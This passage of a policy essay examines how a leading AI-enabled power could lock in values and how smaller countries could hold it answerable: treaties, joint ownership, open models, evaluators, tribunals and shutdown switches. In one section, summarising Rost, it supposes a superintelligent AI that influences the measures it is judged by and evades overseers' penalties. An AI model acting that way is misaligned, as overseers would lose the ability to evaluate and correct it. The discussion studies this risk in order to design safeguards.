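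MacAskill concludes that committing to one vision of the ideal future now would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for what he calls "viatopia", a state of the world from which society can steer towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He thinks viatopia would probably have a very low risk of catastrophe and room for many moral views.

### When a mistake becomes permanent

In the past, bad values often lost their hold because their defenders died, lost a war or could not control what their children believed. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI as capable as people could make institutions last far longer. Lock-in is a state in which some values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. By the paper's definition, it happens when a previously uncertain feature of the long-term future becomes predictable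 enough that only a much smaller set of outcomes remains likely.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill's essay on the subject, summarises how a hegemon could lock in a constitution:

1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives that AI enough power to enforce it, for instance by building all police and military robots to obey the constitution.
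3. It stores copies of the AI in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. As the working AIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving this to the Supreme Court. But Madison's ghost could only say what he had meant by freedom of the press in the 1790s. He would know nothing about AI tutors, and whoever explained them to him might have a particular answer in mind. The plan also needs a reliable way to give an AI the intended goal, and nobody has one yet.

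A government could lock in its values without setting out to. If it can secure its position for ten years, it can use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Good intentions do not prevent lock-in, because a liberal government might think it reckless to leave any chance that fascists would one day replace it. Persuasion alone could also lock in values if every powerful actor came to share the leading power's values and none was likely to change its mind.

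MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is his personal judgement, and it can't be checked against past regimes because none had the relevant technology. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he called lock-in a weak point of his case and described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

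### What variety is worth

Mill thought Europe kept improving because its peoples were so different. Each would have gladly forced the others onto its own path, but such attempts rarely succeeded for long, so all of them eventually benefited from what the others had found. On this account, Europe's variety survived because nobody was strong enough to end it, but a leading AI-enabled power might be.

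A small model shows what could be lost. Imagine ten independent societies that each have a 10 per cent chance of discovering an important moral improvement, as the idea of abolishing slavery once was. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65,

or 65 per cent. If they had merged into one society that thought alike, the chance would be 10 per cent.

This comparison overstates the benefit of variety, because a discovery helps other societies only if they adopt it. If no society copied another, one in ten would have the improvement on average. The merged society has a one in ten chance of giving it to everyone, which is equally good on average. Variety therefore has an advantage only when societies can learn from one another, so the model doesn't support keeping them isolated.

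The societies may not be independent either. If they got their schoolbooks and AI advisers from three suppliers, they might think like three societies instead of ten. The chance of a discovery would then be 27 per cent.

Some societies will also become cruel. Suppose each separate society has a 10 per cent chance of this, while the merged society has only a 2 per cent chance because a well-meaning leading power runs it. If the improvement is worth 1 to each society that has it and cruelty reduces a society's value by *c*, ten independent societies that copy freely have an average expected value of 0.65 − 0.10*c*. The merged society's expected value is 0.10 − 0.02*c*, which is higher when *c* is above about 6.9.

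| Arrangement | Average share of societies with the improvement | Merging is better on average if cruelty is |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent societies, and all the others copy a discovery | 65% | More than 6.9 times as bad as the improvement is good |
| Ten independent societies, and half of the others copy | 38% | More than 3.4 times as bad |
| Three blocs that each think alike, and all the others copy | 27% | More than 2.1 times as bad |
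| Ten independent societies, and nobody copies | 10% | Bad at all |

Many people would say that slavery is more than seven times as bad as an ordinary moral improvement is good, so merging can easily do better in the model. But this depends on the 2 per cent figure, which in practice would probably be the leading power's own estimate of its chance of becoming cruel. If its real chance were 10 per cent, like everyone else's, separate societies would do better in the first three rows however bad cruelty was. Merging would also make it more likely that all ten societies became cruel, leaving nobody outside to shelter refugees. At 10 per cent, the chance of this would be one in ten if they merged and one in ten billion if they stayed separate.

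The permanence of the merger matters just as much. A merged society with a 10 per cent chance of discovering the improvement in each generation would also have a 65 per cent chance of discovering it within ten generations. Merging would then delay moral progress, which is bad for everyone who lives during the delay, but lock-in could stop that progress permanently.

A large society can also be very varied. Mill wrote that where people are free, there are as many possible centres of improvement as there are individuals. If he is right, the leading power would do better to spread the freedom to experiment than to spread its own results.

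### Exporting procedures instead of values

The leading power could try to reduce this risk by exporting only procedures, such as free speech, open debate and the right to leave. If it was wrong about marriage, for example, people with these procedures could discover the mistake and change course. Its ministers might also call the procedures neutral, since every society could use them to choose its own values.

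The elders would disagree. These procedures treat a girl's marriage as her own decision, just as an AI tutor does when it invites her to decide for herself. The right to leave would also change how people live, because parents have to bargain with a daughter they know can leave. Mill did not claim that his case for freedom was neutral. He thought people who let custom choose for them never develop their own judgement, which a society built on obedience values much less than he did.

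But the leading power would not be neutral if it simply accepted the elders' refusal. Some people in the smaller country want these procedures, including the young woman who cannot marry without the elders' consent, and the elders would be refusing on her behalf. The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1972, when it let Amish parents in Wisconsin take their children out of school at about fourteen. Justice William Douglas objected that the courts had heard from only one of the children, and that another might want to be a pianist or an astronaut.

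Mill offered a test for such cases when some of his contemporaries wanted to send an expedition against the Mormons in Utah. He strongly disapproved of polygamy, but he did not think any community had "a right to force another to be civilised". He would have left the Mormons alone as long as they attacked nobody, anyone dissatisfied was free to leave, and no victims asked for outside help. He thought outsiders could still send missionaries to argue against polygamy.

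The US government used force of law instead. In 1887 Congress dissolved the Mormon church as a legal corporation and took the vote away from Utah's women, who had held it since 1870. Many of these women had defended polygamy. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, as Moorhouse and MacAskill note. The pressure changed what people believed, and many readers will think they are better off, but the women it was supposed to help lost their say in the matter.

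Mill's test protects the elders from interference only if the young woman can leave and has not asked for help. If she asks, the test does not specify how much outsiders may do. A visa or a university place would meet her request, whereas a new marriage law would also bind people who had not asked for help. Even with an open border, she would need money, somewhere to live and enough schooling to know what other lives are possible, and a child has almost none of these.

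Exporting procedures means exporting some values too, but it makes mistakes easier to correct. A woman who leaves her community can come back, and one who has heard both sides of a debate can still decide to obey the elders. But even good procedures should stay open to change. Open debate might work badly if one side had a far more persuasive AI, and a leading power that had locked in its rules for debate could not fix them.

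### The case against holding back

An actor that might be wrong can still be justified in pressing its values on others. Britain was fallible in 1807, when Parliament banned the slave trade, but its case against slavery was overwhelming. Leaving the trade alone would also have meant acting on a fallible belief, namely that Britain should not interfere. Mill's argument allows for acting despite fallibility, since he wanted people to act on beliefs that had stood up to criticism.

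Variety does not excuse cruelty either. Mill praised "experiments of living" that people try at their own risk and without injuring others, but elders who choose a girl's husband are experimenting with her life. The variety model obscures this because it includes what other societies learn from an experiment but not who suffered in it. If the elders' rule led to killings, the arguments about intervening against atrocities would apply.

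Keeping quiet would also influence the future. If the leading power says nothing about marriage, children in the smaller country will learn the elders' values, or perhaps those of a less scrupulous exporter of values. The leading power can foresee this as easily as the effects of speaking, so it cannot avoid responsibility by doing nothing. It can, however, choose methods that leave the elders free to respond.

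The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explores this tension in his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, which he summarised in a lecture at Stanford (Carlsmith 2024). The series is about how agents with different values should treat one another and the ethics of seeking and sharing power. He uses the term "deep atheism" for a fundamental mistrust of both nature and bare intelligence. People who feel it do not expect things to go well if left alone, and Carlsmith observes that this can make them want extreme control over the universe. He calls the active, controlling side of life "yang", and much of the series is about how it goes wrong.

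*An Even Deeper Atheism* asks why this mistrust should stop at AI. If a powerful machine with slightly wrong values would ruin the future, a powerful human with slightly wrong values might too. The leading power could use this reasoning against the elders, but its citizens could also use it against one another, and each would end up wanting to control all the rest.

Another essay, *Being Nicer than Clippy*, takes its name from an imaginary AI that would turn everything into paperclips. Carlsmith urges humans to be a species that aliens would not need to fear the way we fear such a machine. The smaller country could ask the same of the leading power. Its people would have less to fear from a power with strange values that left others alone than from one that shared nearly all their values but insisted that they adopt the rest of its own.

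Leaving room for others can be dangerous. Carlsmith's *Deep atheism and AI risk* gives the example of Timothy Treadwell, who tried to live gently among wild bears until one ate him. A rival that wanted to lock in its own values could pose a similar danger to the leading power, which would have good reason to guard against it. But the smaller country could not harm the leading power in this way, whatever its elders taught about marriage.

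## Ways to make a leading power answerable to others

On Pettit's view, the leading power would stop dominating the smaller country only if the people there gained control over what it could do to them. The leading power could give them some control by binding itself by treaty, sharing ownership of its AI, letting others turn to rival suppliers, submitting to inspectors and judges, or building limits into the AI itself.

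### Treaties that tie the strongest party down

Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, asks what a country does when winning a great war leaves it far more powerful than any other. It can dominate the others, abandon them, or build institutions that limit what every country may do, including itself. He finds that leading states have relied more and more on institutions, from Britain in 1815 to the United States after 1945, which led the creation of the United Nations and NATO.

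A leading power can benefit itself as well as others by accepting limits. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, and they cooperate more readily with a leader that has bound itself to rules. The leader can also write those rules while it is strong, and they may still serve it after it declines. Ikenberry says such arrangements "limit the returns to power". He compares them to a constitution, under which a party can accept losing an election because the winner cannot use office to take everything. Roland (2003), reviewing Ikenberry's book, adds that no one can assume any one state or ideology is right, so states have to work out what is right through compromise as they run institutions together.

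Whether a leading power accepts shared rules depends on how long it expects to stay ahead. Suppose it gains 10 a year by dominating while it is ahead, but only 2 a year once others catch up and shut it out. Under shared rules, it gains 7 a year throughout.

| Years the leader stays ahead, out of 50 | Total gain if it dominates | Total gain if it accepts rules |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 260 | 350 |
| 30 | 340 | 350 |
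| 40 | 420 | 350 |

A leading power that expects to decline does better by accepting limits on its power. Ikenberry thinks a wide gap in power makes agreement on such limits easier, because the leading power has more to offer and weaker states have more to fear from it. That seems right for the winners of past wars, who could expect their rivals to recover. A leading power that expected AI to keep widening its lead would have much less reason to accept limits.

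The limits set on American power in 1945 have held better than many people predicted. NATO survived the end of the Cold War, and America's allies did not band together against the United States. But Ikenberry concedes that the United States tried to lock other countries into its institutions while leaving itself as free as possible. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller praises Ikenberry's *After Victory* but doubts that bodies such as NATO and the World Trade Organization really bind their members. In *Reflections on After Victory*, Ikenberry revisits his argument in light of the Iraq War and what he calls the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the post-war order.

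Two trade disputes suggest that such limits most benefit those who can hurt the leading power economically. In 2003 the WTO ruled against American steel tariffs, the EU prepared to retaliate, and President Bush lifted the tariffs within weeks. In 2005 the WTO ruled against the United States again, this time for the Caribbean state of Antigua and Barbuda in a dispute over online gambling, and it later authorised Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. Antigua lacked the EU's ability to hurt the United States, and more than a decade later it was still asking for a settlement.

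If the leading power signed a treaty to leave family law alone and accepted a joint tribunal, the smaller country would be in Antigua's position. The tribunal could rule publicly that the leading power had broken the treaty, but could not make it comply. The leading power could also withdraw. In an interview published as *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0* (Maben, 2026), Ikenberry said that the order had become more likely to collapse, though its institutions were "very hard to kill". For example, a president needs an act of Congress to take the United States out of NATO, but can badly weaken the alliance without one. He expects other countries to keep mistrusting the United States even under a friendlier president, because they now know that American voters might reverse course again. He wants Congress to take back some of the president's powers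 over tariffs and security. A treaty would likewise protect the smaller country most if the leading power's own legislature and courts were willing to enforce it.

### Owning the technology together

From 1965, Intelsat, an organisation that many countries owned jointly, ran satellites that carried telephone calls and television across the oceans. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, proposes the organisation as a model for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does essentially all economically relevant mental work as well as the most capable people.

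Intelsat gave votes in proportion to each member's expected use of the system. The United States began with 60.1 per cent, and the rules guaranteed that it would never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States needed some European support. On matters such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after sixty days, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

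The United States could have built the system alone, but it chose to share because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in poorer countries and needed other governments to permit ground stations on their soil. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, so they settled for a promise to renegotiate. The permanent rules that followed in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent and moved management from an American company to Intelsat itself. This arrangement lasted until 2001, when Intelsat's members privatised it under pressure from competitors.

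Both sides had expected America's technical lead to shrink. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that if America's lead in AI grew instead, the US government might be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the idea into a draft treaty, which MacAskill offers as work in progress. The United States would found the project with eight other countries: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and could decide most questions alone. Releasing a model, or changing the values that developers train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block it. The leaders of every founding country would have access to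 switches that shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could run the model until two-thirds of the founders agreed.

These checks would constrain the United States but do little for the smaller country. The plan reserves 10 per cent of the shares for countries that agree not to train frontier models, half split equally and half by population. If 180 countries qualified and the smaller country had 10 million people, it would get about 0.03 per cent. A seat on the board requires more than 1 per cent of the investment. The country would receive an income, cheap but restricted use of the AI, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty. If it refused the terms, it would lose access to AI-related trade. MacAskill admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's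 population", but thinks a wider one may be impossible.

The founders would also have much in common. All nine are democracies in which adults choose whom they marry, and they might well agree to train that value into every model. Sharing control among like-minded countries protects each of them from the others but does little to protect a country that disagrees with them all. The project would also have a monopoly, at least for a while, so the smaller country could not switch to another supplier.

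Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) would leave AGI development to companies and let people and governments everywhere buy shares, with a cap of perhaps 20 per cent for any one country. The host government would promise not to nationalise these companies, but could still stop them from releasing dangerous products. Bostrom thinks property law is more robust than a new institution, and that foreign investors would have less reason to race against a company they partly owned.

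He compares this with a nationalised American project using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. If Americans, who are 4.2 per cent of the world's people, shared such a project equally and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. For the world's shareholdings it is probably 0.90 to 0.92, so open investment would be a little less unequal.

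But a shareholder's portion of the votes can be much smaller than its portion of the shares. Bostrom imagines a company in which some shares have one vote each and others have 1,000. If only 1 per cent of the shares were of the second kind, their owners would have 91 per cent of the votes. A smaller country that put $50 billion into ordinary shares of such a company, if it were worth $5 trillion, would own 1 per cent of it and have 0.09 per cent of the votes. In comments on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom argued that the model offers a "dual veto", because the company and the host government must both favour a project before it goes ahead. If both are in the leading power, the smaller country has no veto. One commenter objected that the plan would enrich founders and early investors who had put everyone at risk, and Bostrom replied that governments could tax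 those gains.

### Being able to go elsewhere

A customer who can leave has some control over a supplier without having to outvote it. The smaller country's hospitals could fall back on an open-weight model, but how much this helps depends on that model's quality. Suppose the leading power's newest medical AI is worth $300 million a year to the smaller country, and the best open model is always one year behind. The leading power can extract roughly the difference between $300 million and the open model's annual value by threatening to withdraw its AI.

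| How fast the AI's value grows | Value of the year-old open model | What a threat to withdraw is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | $273 million | $27 million |
| Doubles each year | $150 million | $150 million |
| Quadruples each year | $75 million | $225 million |

An open model that stays one year behind the leading models gives less protection as progress speeds up. Open models also reach people who want to build weapons, and nobody can recall a model once it is released. A leading power could therefore have an honest reason to restrict open models, even though the restriction would also keep its customers dependent.

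A country can train its own model instead of relying on a foreign one. In 2025, Swiss public universities released Apertus, a model whose training data and methods anyone can inspect, but they trained it on American chips. A national programme also gives power to whoever runs it. For example, community elders could commission a tutor that tells every girl to obey them, and girls might have more freedom with a foreign tutor.

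Several middle powers could do more together. MacAskill suggests that democracies outside the United States form a coalition before they negotiate with it and, if necessary, threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI". Airbus is an encouraging but slow precedent. European companies founded it in 1970, and it did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. The chip supply offers faster leverage, because ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan make products that American AI developers cannot currently get elsewhere. This leverage would disappear if the United States built its own factories or bought enough chips first.

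The smaller country has no company like ASML, so it would depend on allies who might trade its interests away and might dislike its marriage law as much as the leading power does. Leaving a service also would not protect it from drones, hackers or a persuasive AI that people can reach on their phones.

### Inspectors and courts of appeal

Outside evaluators can find problems that a company would prefer to hide. In November 2026, a month after Anthropic gave METR's staff employee-like access, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

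The risks evaluators test for matter as much as the access they are given. In June, Amodei called for compulsory outside testing of the largest models, with government power to block their release. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could worsen the other three. He would limit the blocking power to these risks so that governments could not use it to favour their friends. This restriction is sensible at home, but the tests would miss harmful influence on people abroad, such as an AI tutor that quietly turned foreign pupils against their elders.

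Governments have made broader promises. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight. This is only a request so far, but the UN does give smaller countries a seat.

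None of this yet gives people in the smaller country anywhere to take a complaint. The World Bank's Inspection Panel is a modest model. Since 1993, any two or more people who believe a Bank-financed project has harmed them, or is likely to, have been able to ask the panel to investigate whether the Bank broke its own rules. After the panel's first case, in 1995, the Bank withdrew from a large dam in Nepal. A similar panel for exported AI could hear complaints from fathers who thought an AI tutor was biased against them, and from young women whose government would never complain on their behalf. This would avoid a weakness of treaties, which usually let only governments bring a case.

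But the Inspection Panel can only investigate and report. It has influence because the Bank's staff answer to a board, which can act on what the panel finds. The leading power's cabinet has no board above it, so it could publish every finding and apologise without changing what it does.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

A government that wants to break the law usually needs people to help it, and some of them may refuse. Amodei worries that a drone army would not refuse. He proposes that autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, answer to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers instead of blindly obeying whoever gives the command. Judges or a legal panel might control an "off switch", developers might train the systems to look for legitimate authority and respond to it, or both.

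Amodei would also forbid the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and give anyone facing adverse government action the right to AI advice as capable as the government's own. These protections are for a country's own people. He sees a case for using autonomous weapons against foreign adversaries, and his examples of adverse action are regulatory and legal proceedings. The father in the smaller country would therefore have no right to an AI adviser when a foreign ministry sets out to change his mind.

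The removal of the Cherokee shows why it matters which authority the machines would obey. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no power to impose its laws on the Cherokee nation, and Georgia largely ignored the ruling. Machines that answered to the court might have refused to help Georgia. But Congress, in which the Cherokee had no vote, had passed a law in 1830 to promote the removal of Native American nations from the region, and in 1836 the Senate ratified a treaty in which a minority faction of the Cherokee gave up the nation's land. Soldiers drove most of the nation out in 1838. Machines that answered to Congress would probably have done the same.

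The smaller country would gain more if the leading power's systems also had to obey a joint tribunal. If the tribunal forbade an intervention, the drones would not fly, so its ruling would be enforced, unlike Antigua's. But whoever can retrain the drones could remove this restriction, so the smaller country would also need a say over retraining and some protection against secret loyalties.

### Measuring the proposals against a checklist

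*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) lists qualities that people with very different politics should want in any plan for governing superintelligence. Some of these qualities reveal conflicts among the proposals.

| What a good plan should do | What helps | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Share the benefits with everyone exposed to the risk | Reserving shares for countries outside the project | Selling shares only to those who can pay |
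| Keep wealth and power from becoming needlessly concentrated | Rival suppliers | A joint monopoly |
| Allow drastic action in time to prevent a catastrophe | Shared shutdown switches | Open models that nobody can recall |
| Decide quickly | Leaving daily decisions to a company | Treaties and large majorities |
| Adapt rules to new circumstances | Temporary agreements, as at Intelsat | Fixed limits inside machines |

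A kind hegemon could do well on most of this list by acting fast, preventing catastrophes and giving everyone a comfortable income. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a rich enough state might transform life everywhere by giving away 0.1 per cent of its output. They do offer a reason to spread power, which is that most people would rather be certain of running their own life than have a one in ten chance of running ten people's lives. But no item on the list requires that people control whoever governs them. Bostrom and colleagues say the list is incomplete, and anyone who cares about domination would have to add that requirement.

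### When the gap itself is the problem

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, doubts that any formal right can do this job once one party is far more capable than the rest. He considers a superintelligent AI with a limited public task, such as checking that countries keep a treaty, which humans have the legal right to overrule or shut down. He also assumes that it is at least trying to do what they asked. His argument against relying on that right goes roughly like this:

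1. A right to overrule someone protects people only if they can tell when to use it and can make their decision stick.
2. To tell when to use it, they must be able to judge how the other party is performing.
3. If the other party is capable enough, they cannot follow its reasons, and it can influence the measures by which they judge it.
4. It may also be able to get round any penalty they impose.
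5. So they have the right on paper, while the other party keeps the power to interfere as it likes.
6. The usual republican remedy is to redesign the institution, but here the power comes from the gap in ability, which a new design would leave in place.

Rost judges proposals by six criteria: legitimacy, accountability, whether people can correct or shut down the system, non-domination, limits on the system's scope, and how well everything else holds up if the system fails. In ordinary institutions, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, for instance, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint a different one. Rost argues that with a superintelligence, several checks would fail together because they all need overseers who can evaluate what it does.

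If three independent checks each miss 30 per cent of abuses, only 2.7 per cent of abuses will escape all three. But if the checks all rely on the same experts, and those experts fail to understand 30 per cent of cases, three checks are no better than one.

Limits on scope would also be hard to maintain. If the leading power's AI ran the smaller country's hospitals well, that country's parliament might vote to hand over the water supply, and later the courts. After an earthquake, it might hand over more in a hurry. Every step could be lawful and even wise, yet the country would end up running very little for itself.

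Rost is writing about a single AI system, and his objection applies less fully to a state. The leading power's ministers are human, and the elders can understand why they dislike the marriage law. Voters and judges in the leading power can follow such arguments too. But when ministers act on AI advice that nobody can understand, they may not be able to explain their own decisions.

Some kinds of control also need very little understanding. A patient can dismiss a surgeon without knowing any surgery. If the leading power could change the AI tutor only with the smaller country's consent, ministers could refuse any change they did not understand. But they would then give up many useful improvements, and they would be under growing pressure to consent. Rost suggests confining such systems to areas where people can judge the results. People can easily check whether a well has run dry, but they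 would find it harder to tell whether a tutor has made children wiser.

The weaker party could also have its own AI. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. They suggest that consent should perhaps count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an "AI guardian" had approved the deal. An adviser need not be as capable as the AI it checks, since finding a flaw in a plan is often easier than making one. Checking works best where there is a definite test, as when a computer checks a mathematical proof. A treaty on schooling has no such test, but an adviser could still point out a clause that lets the leading power rewrite the others.

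Whether an AI adviser can protect a smaller country from the leading power depends mainly on who controls it. An adviser supplied by the leading power could not, but one running on the smaller country's own computers might, especially if ministers compared its advice with that of a rival's model. Rost likewise thinks that several AI systems checking one another might ease the problem of domination, provided they did not collude. A guardian with the power to refuse deals is riskier than an adviser because it could come to dominate the country itself.

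Acting early would avoid part of Rost's objection, since he describes what happens after the gap has opened. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI progress becomes explosive, the first project to build AGI may at some point be able to decide what happens to the world. It might then give power back, but only by choice. Before that point, the project still needs things that other countries have. In the 1960s, the United States was far ahead in satellites but still needed radio frequencies, which an international body allocated by a vote in which each country counted equally. A small country today might have spare electricity, a good site for a data centre, or a vote in some similar body.

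In return, the country should ask for things that would still work after the gap had opened, such as its hospitals having their own copy of the AI they use. Shared shutdown switches would help for as long as the leading power needed the data centres those switches controlled. If the leading power could move its models to new data centres within a year, the agreement would also have to give others the right to inspect those centres and install switches there before they began operating.
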